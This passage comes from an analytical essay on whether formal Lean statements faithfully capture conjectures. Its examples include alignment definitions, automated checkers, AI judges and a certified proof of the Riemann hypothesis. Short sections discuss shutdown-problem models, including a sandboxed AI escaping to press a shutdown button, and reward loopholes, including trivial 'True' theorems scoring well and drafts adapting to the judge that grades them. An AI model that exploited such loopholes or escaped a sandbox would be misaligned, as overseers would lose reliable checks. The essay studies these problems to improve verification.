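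The remark relies on a footnote that contains a slip of its own. The footnote takes an ordinary circuit with one output bit and builds a reversible circuit that leaves its input (x, y, z) unchanged if the original outputs 1 on x, and flips the bits of z if it outputs 0. According to the footnote, the new circuit has property P if and only if the original is satisfiable (outputs 1 for some x), but the correct word is "unsatisfiable". If the original outputs 1 on some x, setting z to all zeros gives an input and an output that both end in n zeros, which P forbids. The intended argument is sound, but formalizing the footnote as written would produce a false lemma.

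ARC thinks its conjecture may have further faults, and that it is more likely to be "true for unsatisfying reasons" than false for unsatisfying ones. It also concedes that proving the conjecture would not quite establish what ARC believes, since V might accept advice that describes no structure in the circuit.

### Definitions, test cases and reviewers

The two examples support the premise about open choices to different degrees. Corrigibility lacks an agreed meaning, while ARC's conjecture lacks only a few details. The premise about library definitions is weaker than it looks, because the shutdown model needs only finite sets, weighted sums and maxima, which Mathlib has. Mathlib does lack definitions of "manipulate", "sub-agent" and "shut down", but nobody could import these from another field either. Soares and colleagues point out that "shut down" is unclear for an agent partway through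 constructing a building. Shutting down might mean dropping its machines at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spending days dismantling what it had built.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, compares alignment research today with information theory before the concept of entropy, and suggests that formalizing the right intuitive concepts could make intractable problems approachable. If so, finding the definitions is a large part of the research, and a formalizer who supplies one to complete a Lean file is doing that research without noticing.

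Test cases exist, but most are negative. For example, any definition of manipulation should apply to the agent that builds the arm, and any definition of corrigibility should exclude the agent with constant utility. There is no undisputed positive example, so a definition may pass every test because nothing satisfies it. ARC's conjecture has both positive and negative examples, since the circuit that flips every bit has property P and the circuit that changes nothing does not. Eric Neyman, who also works at ARC, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had a very obvious reason for it. Such cases can test a Lean definition of P, but they cannot show whether large circuits also have reasons that a short string can convey.

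Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this approach. That number is small, but it is an imperfect measure of how many people can check a statement. De Bona found the ambiguity as a reader of a public post and got an answer from the people who wrote the conjecture. A newly posed conjecture has few experts, but the person who posed it is often available to explain what it means, whereas nobody can now ask Erdős about his.

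### What a proof would be worth

A proof of an unintended variant often has some value in ordinary mathematics. But people usually want a theorem in alignment theory as a premise in an argument about real systems, and the variant may not support that argument.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a sandboxed AI system whose goal is to press a shutdown button outside the sandbox. Its "Informal Theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The assumptions include that developers will try out a system of intermediate strength before any dangerous one, that this system will break out and press the button at once, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems. The conclusion follows in a few steps, and a Lean proof would be short, but much depends on the premises. Capabilities might jump past the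 intermediate level, the system might not pursue its goal, and developers might not stop. The paper discusses these assumptions openly, whereas a Lean file would just list them as hypotheses and an announcement might omit them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a similar gap in arguments for existential risk. Several theorems are meant to show that it is hard to ensure people can shut down an AI agent before it causes a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the theorems support the conclusions about risk only with substantial further assumptions and evidence. Checking them in Lean would not narrow that gap, even if every formal statement matched its informal version.

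A theorem in economics or physics may also depend on how well its model fits the world, so this premise is not unique to alignment. It makes the consequences of misformalization worse, because a convenient definition can change what people believe about safety as well as the status of a mathematical problem. It does not make misformalization more frequent.

### Machine-checked results so far

A short search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI prover settled an alignment conjecture with a vacuous or trivial proof. This is weak evidence that such proofs are rare, because few alignment conjectures seem to have Lean versions that a prover could attempt.

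The most similar case in which an AI found a result is a success. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, compared two ways of describing a finite string of letters. A zipline program builds the string by interleaving shorter ones, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. An arithmetic repetition system copies letters from one evenly spaced set of positions to a later one. She proved that, for a string of length n, the smallest repetition system is larger than the smallest zipline program by a factor of at most a constant times n^(1/3), and asked whether this factor was the best possible.

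*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) reports that the correct exponent for the loss factor is 1/4. The factor never exceeds 2n^(1/4), and for large n some strings come close to n^(1/4). AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's Codex, which Mayer set up and directed, found that the loss is not polylogarithmic. Claude agents formalized the results in Lean with only the standard axioms. Codex compared the formal statements with the text, and Mayer personally checked the Lean definitions and the statements of the main results.

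Mathlib lacked Kosoy's concepts, just as it lacks "manipulation", but hers had exact definitions on paper, so Mayer could compare the paper and formal versions line by line. The result also needs little interpretation. Kosoy has an efficient algorithm that predicts the next letter of a string and makes few mistakes if the string has a small repetition system. She had hoped to extend this guarantee to strings with small zipline programs, and the result rules out the most direct way of doing so. It does not immediately affect whether an AI system is safe.

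The other relevant case contains empty definitions but no AI prover. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean and then defines what it means for an AI system to have "aligned" preferences. Here are two of the conditions, with shortened names:

```
safety    : ∀ p x, catastrophic x → 0 < p x → ∃ q, pref q p
deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
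```

The letters p, q and r stand for lotteries, and "pref q p" means that the AI system ranks q at least as high as p. Li describes the safety condition as establishing "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes". It requires that, for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, some lottery q ranks at least as high as p. Since q can be p itself, every preference relation meets the condition, including one that ranks certain catastrophe first.

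The deference condition appears to be backwards. If "human p r" means that people consider p at least as good as r, as in the notation for the AI system, the inner hypothesis holds whenever people like q at least as much as p. The conclusion is then that the AI system likes p at least as much as q. If the only outcomes are safety and catastrophe and people prefer safety, a system that maximizes the chance of catastrophe satisfies both conditions, while a system that shares people's preferences violates the second. Reading "human p r" in the opposite order would fix this, but Li's comment in the code does not specify an order.

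Li also declares an axiom about reward models, which learn a utility function from people's choices. According to the axiom, if a model fits a nonempty set of choices in which no two directly contradict each other, its preferences are complete and transitive. The Lean definition gives each model a preference relation based on its utility function, but only as a default that the user can replace. If the set contains a single choice of p over q, and the user replaces the default with a relation containing only that pair, all the hypotheses hold. But the relation is not complete, because it does not rank p as at least as good as itself. The axiom is therefore false, and Lean can prove any statement from it.

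The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not depend on any of these definitions. They would matter if someone asked a prover to show that systems with "aligned" preferences have some desirable property. The test lemma "a system that prefers catastrophe is not aligned" would have exposed the first two faults, because it is false under Li's definition.

### Does looseness matter that much?

About 87% of the errors that the maintainers fixed in *Formal Conjectures* were translation errors in adequately worded problems, so careful wording would not have prevented them. But these corrections are probably weak evidence about loosely worded conjectures, because the collection draws on the mathematical literature, where most problems have precise wording to begin with. Other Lean benchmarks select for precision more explicitly. The Lean project's lean-eval, for instance, calls for problems that one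 can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup, so "Find a corrigible utility function" would not qualify.

The 87% is also a share of errors, not a rate per problem. In an invented example, 100 precise problems produce 13 translation errors and 2 errors from incomplete or faulty wording, so translation accounts for 87% of the errors. If 100 loosely worded problems produce the same 13 translation errors but 40 wording errors, the share falls to 25%, even though translation is equally reliable. The figure from *Formal Conjectures* therefore cannot establish whether loosely worded conjectures are more prone to misformalization. Nobody has published a comparable count for alignment conjectures.

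A better objection is that a trivial proof can help. ARC learned from the verifier that sampled random inputs that the first version of its conjecture was too weak, and it has said that it would revise the current version if somebody found a similar trick. Similarly, the constant utility function shows that a definition of "accepts shutdown" has to rule out ties. A prover that finds such proofs within minutes would let authors test many wordings before publishing one. They could do this even if the original claim was loosely worded, provided that they read each proof and have not yet announced that the conjecture is settled.

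## Automatic checks that a statement matches its source

Running a prover on a draft is one of several checks that need little human attention. Some checks examine only the formal statement and can show that it is false, vacuous or suspiciously easy. Others compare it with something else, such as the informal problem, a trusted Lean version or a translation back into English. Each misses some errors that another would catch.

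### Static checkers

Most of the static checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn when they cannot prove a condition that an operation needs, such as b ≠ 0 for a / b. They run on a statement after Lean has inferred the types its author left implicit, and they try three standard tactics on each condition. One looks for the condition among the theorem's hypotheses, another applies Mathlib's simplification rules, and the third solves linear arithmetic over whole numbers.

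For example, if the theorem assumes that a whole number b is positive, the arithmetic tactic derives b ≠ 0 and no warning appears. The tactics prove about 60% of the conditions that do hold, so the other 40% cause false alarms. This often happens because the condition is part of a variable's type, such as "positive real number", where the tactics do not find it.

To reduce the false alarms, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ask an AI model to look for the missing condition in the surrounding code. They tested four models on 55 hand-labelled warnings. Three were right about 82% of the time. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3, kept practically every warning and was still right 68.5% of the time, so the filtering gains about 14 percentage points over doing nothing. (The error counts for the models imply about 17 false alarms among the 55 warnings, although the paper gives 13 elsewhere.)

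GPT-5.2 cut the full set of ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277, reportedly without losing any confirmed problem. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller test, in which the same model dismissed seven real problems.

Two other checkers look for conclusive defects. One has Lean compute whether the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails for small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It can miss counterexamples that are large or that involve real numbers, which Lean generally cannot compare by computation. The other tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. It easily detects "x < 0 and x > 0", but it would probably miss the contradiction in CombiBench's faulty problem about periodic words. That contradiction appears only after applying the "no smaller period" hypothesis to 0, and the checker's tactics do not normally choose such values.

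A simpler checker reports variables that a theorem introduces but never uses. These are often left over from copying, or a sign that the translator dropped a condition.

### Provers as auditors

The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, as well as on the existing collection. A quick proof or disproof warns them that a statement may be misformalized, because a default value, a forgotten small case or a missing hypothesis often lets a single degenerate example settle the statement.

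This check fails when the wrong statement is about as hard as the right one. For example, the mistranslation of Goldbach's conjecture that uses differences of primes instead of sums is also an open problem. A prover will presumably fail to prove or disprove either version, so its failure doesn't show which one the translator wrote.

A failed run is much weaker evidence about whether a statement is faithful than a successful one. Suppose that 14 of 100 open statements are unfaithful, and that a prover settles 8 of these and 1 of the 86 faithful ones. Then 8 of the 9 settled statements are unfaithful, which is 89% compared with 14% before the run. Among the 91 unsettled statements, 6 are unfaithful, or about 7%.

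| Prover's result | Unfaithful | Faithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or disproof found | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Nothing found | 6 | 85 | 7% |

A success is a good reason to inspect a statement. A failure lowers the chance of an error from 14% to 7%, mostly because it makes simple mistakes less likely.

Stronger provers will expose more formalization errors, but they will also settle more correctly formalized conjectures, so a proof will be weaker evidence of an error. *Formal Conjectures* chose 100 open statements as a fixed test set, and 13 have since received formal proofs. Someone has to read each proof to find out whether it settles the original conjecture or depends on an error in the formal statement.

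### Test lemmas

Before anyone attempts the conjecture, test lemmas should check each definition against an example that should satisfy it and one that should not. An author who defines "all coefficients of f are odd" should prove that x + 1 has this property and that x + 2 does not. The first lemma would have exposed the faulty definition that also required the zero coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. No polynomial satisfied that definition, so the second lemma alone would not have caught the error.

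*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements (general facts about a new definition, which other files can reuse). Together they make up 36.4% of the collection. Lean can prove many of them by direct computation.

| Type | Statements | With a known formal proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2,144 | 2,109 | 35 |
| API | 608 | 598 | 10 |

A test lemma is useful only once it has a proof, since Lean accepts a false lemma with "sorry" in place of its proof.

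Known special cases can test a formalized conjecture. Hadamard matrices are square grids of 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in half of their positions. The conjecture is that they exist in every size 4k, and mathematicians have confirmed this up to k = 166. *Formal Conjectures* recommends stating such solved cases alongside the general conjecture, because a disproof of one would indicate a faulty definition.

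Test lemmas do not check how a theorem combines its definitions. The definitions of "prime" and "even" can pass every test when the theorem uses a difference where the source has a sum. An author who misunderstands a concept may also write test lemmas that repeat the mistake.

### Proving equivalence to a trusted statement

If a trusted Lean version of a statement exists, a program can try to prove that a new version is equivalent to it. BEq+, a test that Poiroux and colleagues developed, uses automated tactics to try to prove that each version implies the other. If both proofs succeed, the versions are equivalent. If only one succeeds, the new version may be weaker or stronger, or the tactics may have missed the other proof.

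Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, use an extended version of BEq+ to train an AI system that translates theorems and their proofs into Lean. The reward depends on whether the proof is complete and how many of the two implications the test can prove:

| Implications proved | Proof incomplete | Proof complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.90 to 1, depending on the proof's length |

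This scale improves on rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, but its partial credit appears to leave a loophole. Any statement implies True, so a theorem whose conclusion is True satisfies one of the two implications. With its one-step proof, it would score 0.60, more than the 0.50 for the correct theorem with an incomplete proof. Closing the loophole would require a separate check for empty theorems.

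A full match can also mislead when both theorems are easy. If the tactics can prove each theorem on its own, they can prove that each implies the other, even if the theorems concern different things. BEq+ is therefore most informative when its tactics can rearrange a statement but cannot prove it.

An equivalence check that uses weak tactics will wrongly reject a faithful statement if its definitions differ from the reference version's and the tactics can't prove the two equivalent. The larger limitation is that a newly posed conjecture has no trusted Lean version to compare against. Even when a reference version exists, it may be wrong, and a statement that matches it would have the same error.

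### Translating the statement back into English

When there is no reference statement in Lean, an AI model can translate the formal statement back into English, and another model or a person can compare the translation with the source. In their final evaluation, Jana and colleagues also compare the Lean statement with a trusted formal version in another language. Such a version exists for most of the 771 theorems because they come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Two AI judges each make both comparisons, and a statement passes only if all four verdicts are positive.

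The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of four attempts compiled, and the share for which at least one attempt also passed all four comparisons.

| System | Compiled | Also judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |

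The last two systems' statements always compile, but the systems differ by 7 points in faithfulness, so checking that a statement compiles is a poor substitute for comparing it with its source.

Requiring four positive verdicts reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If each comparison accepted a faithful statement 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would accept it only 81% of the time. Allowing four attempts reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, because each unfaithful attempt is another chance for the judges to accept a wrong statement.

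Back-translation can also hide an error. In the faulty version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, 4 / n is a whole-number division. If a model translates it as "the fraction 4/n", it restores the intended meaning, and the English texts will match. Jana and colleagues cite evidence of a similar tendency when AI systems translate into Lean. On one benchmark, the systems often silently corrected invalid proof steps. The translator should at least not see the comment above the theorem, since it could copy the informal problem from there.

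### Changing the statement or the answer

Once a statement has a proof, small changes to it can show what the proof depends on. If the theorem is still provable with False as its conclusion, it is vacuous. If it is still provable without an important hypothesis, that hypothesis may be redundant, or the rest of the theorem may be too weak.

The faulty version of Erdős Problem 480 shows how changing a bound can expose an error. Replacing the bound on the differences, 1/(√5 · n), with 0 makes the intended claim false for any sequence whose terms are all different. The proof of the faulty version still works after this change because it uses n = 0, so it cannot depend on the constant √5.

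For problems that ask for a value, a related test is to prove that only one answer is possible, by showing that if a and b both satisfy the condition, then a = b. The weakened Lean version of the competition problem whose maximum is 112 would fail this test, because 113 and 1,000 also satisfy its condition. Requiring the least upper bound would fix this.

Checking that an answer is unique does not show that it is correct or informative. A mistranslated equation can have exactly one solution, so it can pass the check even when that solution is wrong for the original problem. The check also cannot exclude an answer that restates the question, such as {x | x² − 4 = 0} for the solutions of x² − 4 = 0.

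Most of these tests require a proof or disproof. On a hard open conjecture, a prover is likely to fail both before and after the change, so the comparison is uninformative.

### AI judges

An AI judge reads the informal problem and the Lean statement and decides whether they match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several models on 92 already labeled problems. For each problem, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of six error types, with a definition and three worked examples of that type, for a total of 552 questions. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors (recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87% recall and 30% precision.

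These figures imply that about 85 of the 552 questions concerned a real error and that GPT-5.2 flagged an error about 320 times, or more than three times per problem. It answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. A judge that never flagged an error would have scored about 85% but found none of the real errors.

The low precision is partly due to the scoring. Judges had to answer "no" if a statement had an error of a different type from the one in question, so a judge that noticed a real fault but assigned it to the wrong type was counted as raising a false alarm. Such an alarm may still help someone who only wants to know which statements to reread, but three alarms per problem do little to narrow the search.

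The next table gives the F1 score for each type of error. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

| Type of error | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematical definition | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Missing or incorrect condition | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Wrong quantifier or indexing | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Wrong kind of number or other domain | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Mistranslated logical structure | 0.15 | 0.18 |
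| Fault in the informal problem | 0.10 | 0.29 |

GPT-5.2 did worst on faults in the informal problem. Comparing the two texts does not reveal these faults, because the Lean statement may reproduce them exactly. The judge has to know the mathematics well enough to see that the problem itself is wrong.

Both models date from 2025. The judge in Sage, a 2026 system by Hirtz and colleagues, checks for missing, wrong and added conditions and rates the statement as a whole. Hirtz and colleagues report better figures for this judge, but they measured overall agreement, not the detection of particular errors.

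| Test of Sage's judge | Items | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts chosen to include many hidden errors | 45 | 71.1% |
| ConsistencyCheck | 859 | 85.7% |
| ProofNetVerif | 3,752 | 88.8% |

The first test, which used three Lean annotators, is the most relevant to subtle errors, but it is so small that sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 57% and 82%. The last test uses the ProofNet translations that Poiroux and colleagues published. People accepted only 1,142 of them, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the labels 69.6% of the time. Some of the labels are also disputed.

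A judge becomes a less reliable measure once a system uses it to revise drafts. Sage revises a draft until it compiles and the judge accepts it, for up to five rounds. Hirtz and colleagues also had a separate judge, based on another AI model, score the results on 300 competition problems whose solutions the system had seen. The table gives the share of drafts that compiled and passed each judge.

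| Translation method | Feedback | Sage's judge | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | Lean errors only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Four stages | Lean errors and Sage's judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |
| Single pass | Lean errors only | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Single pass | Lean errors and Sage's judge | 96.3% | 76.3% |

The two judges gave almost the same scores until one of them was used to guide revisions. That judge's scores then rose by 19 to 23 points, while the separate judge's rose by only 2. Some of the larger gain may come from real corrections that the separate judge missed, but the simplest explanation is that, within each run, the system also adapted its drafts to what its own judge would accept. Repeated attempts alone can cause this. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of five bad drafts.

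The separate judge is also biased. When Sage had no solutions to work from, 76.8% of this judge's rejections of Sage's drafts were for asserting that an answer exists. Hirtz and colleagues favour that form in such cases, so the score depends partly on which conventions a judge accepts.

### One wrong statement, every check

The question about sums from Ben Green's list makes a good test case, because its first Lean version omitted a restriction to large N that the source only implies. In slightly simplified form, it was:

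```
theorem green_58 :
    ∀ N : ℕ, 1 ≤ N →
    ∀ A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N, ∀ B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N,
      (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ A.card →
      (N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ) ≤ B.card →
      ∃ m ∈ A + B, m.Composite := by
  sorry
```

"Finset.Icc 1 N" is the set of whole numbers from 1 to N, and "A.card" is the number of elements of A. For comparison, the last column of the table covers a made-up version that correctly requires large N but has 0.48 instead of 0.49.

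| Check | First version, N ≥ 1 | Made-up version, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about default values | No alarm, since it has no division, subtraction, root or logarithm | No alarm, for the same reason |
| Small counterexamples | Probably no alarm, since Lean cannot simply compute the comparison with N^0.49 | No alarm, since no single N can refute a claim about large N |
| Contradictory hypotheses | No alarm, since N = 1 and A = B = {1} satisfy them | No alarm, since A and B can be the whole range |
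| Prover on the statement and its negation | Alarm, from N = 1 | Probably no alarm |
| Test lemmas for "composite" | No alarm, since the definition is correct | No alarm, for the same reason |
| Equivalence to the corrected version | Alarm, since it is stronger | Alarm, since it is stronger |
| Translation back into English | Probably no alarm, since Green's text does not mention large N either | Alarm, since the exponents differ |
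| Changing the statement | Alarm, since the disproof fails once N must be large | No alarm, since there is no proof or disproof to compare |
| Only one answer accepted | No alarm, since only "no" is provable | Nothing to check until someone proves an answer |
| AI judge | Probably no alarm, unless it knows the convention | Alarm, if it compares the exponents |

Proof search catches the first version because it has an easy counterexample. Text comparison is likely to miss it because the Lean statement agrees with what Green wrote. A routine proof search is unlikely to prove or disprove the made-up version, but anyone who compares the exponents can see the mistake. Since N^0.48 is smaller than N^0.49, the made-up version covers more sets, so a proof of it would also answer Green's question. A disproof would require large sets with only prime sums for infinitely many N. The equivalence test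 catches both versions, but only because it uses the corrected statement, which did not exist when someone wrote the first version.

It also helps to rerun the prover after a repair. Requiring N ≥ 2 would exclude the counterexample at N = 1, but the statement would still be false for N = 4. Since 4^0.49 is about 1.97, sets with two members are large enough, and the sums from A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4} are 3, 5 and 7, all prime. The maintainers' condition that N be sufficiently large removes both counterexamples.

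Some mismatches are likely to escape both proof search and text comparison. For example, the Lean version of Erdős Problem 125 used natural density. A back-translation that said only "positive density" would have matched the source, and the statement was too hard for AlphaProof on its own.

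## Whether the match can be certified without human judgment

For results that attract attention, a person still makes the final decision on whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures from Bloom's website that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Fifty of the Lean statements come from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem.

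GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four systems settled none. If one of those two results depended on an error in its statement, the best score would fall by half.

Bloom also made choices that could not be settled by comparing texts. Where *Formal Conjectures* has several versions of a problem, he picked the one he thought represented it best. Where the source contains several candidate questions, he took the one closest to its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, so it replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each value. A disproof of "the answer is 5" would count as a success and would be a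 major result, but it would not determine the number.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe checking only the 18 new statements for faithfulness. In the random sample from *Formal Conjectures*, at least 14% of the statements were unfaithful, and at that rate about 7 of the other 50 would also be unfaithful. The true number is probably lower, because the 50 are prominent problems and Bloom must have read many of the statements to choose among them.

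Review is easier when the result is a concrete object. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps from n-dimensional complex space to itself whose coordinates are polynomials. Such a map is conjectured to have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. A computer algebra system can check a counterexample without Lean by multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

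Somebody still has to confirm that the counterexample belongs to the right setting. Suppose a Lean version allowed any field, meaning any number system with the four basic operations. The polynomial x − x² would then refute that version over the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0, because its derivative is 1 − 2x = 1 but the polynomial sends both 0 and 1 to 0. If the version used real numbers and required only that the determinant never be 0, a counterexample that Sergey Pinchuk published in 1994 would refute it. A three-dimensional counterexample also does not settle the two-dimensional case.

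### The review of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. It certifies both the formal statement and the proof. The reviewers used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog eight days before the announcement.

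| Criterion | How the reviewers checked it |
|---|---|
| The statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis |
| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib |
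| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Software can do everything in this table except vet the definition. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That may be true of the proof, but the same programs would have certified a valid proof of a different statement if Mathlib's definition had been faulty.

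The definition is short. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it in full. With its conditions in a different order, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

ℂ is the set of complex numbers, "→" means "implies", and "s.re" is the real part of s. Under the definition, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

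The zeta function is undefined at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a default value there. That value happens to be about −0.98, not zero, so the condition s ≠ 1 in the definition is redundant. Because the definition includes the condition anyway, a reviewer does not need to know the default value.

Most of the risk is in the definition of "riemannZeta". When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Elsewhere this sum does not converge absolutely, and Mathlib gives such sums the default value 0. A definition that used only this sum would therefore make s = 1/4 a zero, and a prover could "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines.

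Mathlib avoids this. It proves that riemannZeta equals the sum where the real part of s is greater than 1, and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Complex analysis allows only one function with both properties, so these two theorems are unusually strong test lemmas. They fix the value of riemannZeta everywhere except at 1, where its value doesn't affect the hypothesis. A reviewer who accepts them does not have to read how Mathlib constructs the function.

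The definition still depends on a lot of other text. Sutherland exported it with four related statements and everything they rely on, and one checker counted 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof. Nobody reread all of these in a day, but they include basic notions such as complex numbers and limits, which so many other theorems use that someone would probably have found a serious mistake long ago. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition in them.

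The review was feasible mainly because other people had written the statement earlier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work on the zeta function in Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper appeared 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so Loeffler and Stoll had no proof to fit the statement to, and experts had plenty of time to find mistakes. If Claude had written its own definition of the zeta function somewhere in 175,187 files, the reviewers would have had to find it and then prove that it agreed with Mathlib's.

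Because the statement is separate from the proof, the quality of the proof's code does not affect the review. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote, according to Business Standard. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements, so nobody had to review the statements again. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that Comparator matched all five to the separate statement file and that six kernels accepted the proof.

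People have certified the statement but do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

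### When the reference is missing or in dispute

An extension of the proof is harder to review because Mathlib has no agreed statement of the result. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that the method also works for certain zeta functions of larger number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the Lean code compiles but assumes three published theorems as axioms. Somebody still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. If an axiom omits one of the theorem's conditions, it may be false, and Lean could then prove anything from it.

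The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the word "existence". Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to show that the theory exists as a mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. A committee of five physicists examined the claimed proof and later released Lean code with an assessment. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's announcement is misleading, because the official problem description explicitly rules out "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory.

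A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit without showing what the limit is like. For example, any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges, but we can't tell from this alone whether the limit is 0. Woit gives one side of the dispute, and according to a headline he cites, the committee affirmed the result. Checking the Lean proof again would not help, since both sides could accept it and still disagree about whether it proves what the prize text means by existence.

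The answer to a question can depend on how one reads it. In the first part of Erdős Problem 741, the word "density" is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density is still open. Bloom's website marks the problem as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven problems behind AlphaProof Nexus's nine results as unambiguously resolved.

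### The argument that somebody has to vouch for the reference

These cases suggest a general argument that no automatic procedure can certify a match by itself:

1. The intended question is something a person or a field has in mind. It is not a formal object.
2. Automatic checks compare the formal statement with a text or with another formal statement.
3. Such a comparison supports the formal statement only if the text or statement on the other side is itself faithful.
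4. So somebody has to vouch for that reference, and another comparison cannot take their place.

The intended question is not a formal object, except when the organizers of a competition declare that the task is to prove a particular Lean theorem, whatever it means. The formal statement is then the question, so there is nothing to match it against. But organizers who learned that n = 0 solves their problem would usually want to correct it, which means that they had another question in mind. There may also be no definite intention to match. Erdős may never have considered which density he meant in Problem 741, and in that case someone has to choose one.

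Some checks need only the formal statement, not a reference to compare it with. A program can search for contradictory hypotheses or small counterexamples, on the assumption that people rarely mean to pose a vacuous or trivially false question. Such a check can cast doubt on a statement but cannot confirm that it matches the conjecture. For example, "Every even number above 2 is the difference of two primes" passes all these checks but is not Goldbach's conjecture, which is about sums of two primes.

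Comparing several independent translations might also remove the need for a trusted reference. If two translators working separately produce equivalent Lean statements, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Suppose that 5% of informal problems are faulty and that every translator copies the fault. Suppose also that each translator makes a mistake of their own 10% of the time, and that when both do, their mistakes coincide 10% of the time.

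| Per 1,000 problems | One translator | Two translators who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Statements produced | 1,000 | 811 |
| Unfaithful because of the source | 50 | 41 |
| Unfaithful because of the translation only | 95 | 1 |
| Share unfaithful | 14.5% | 5.1% |

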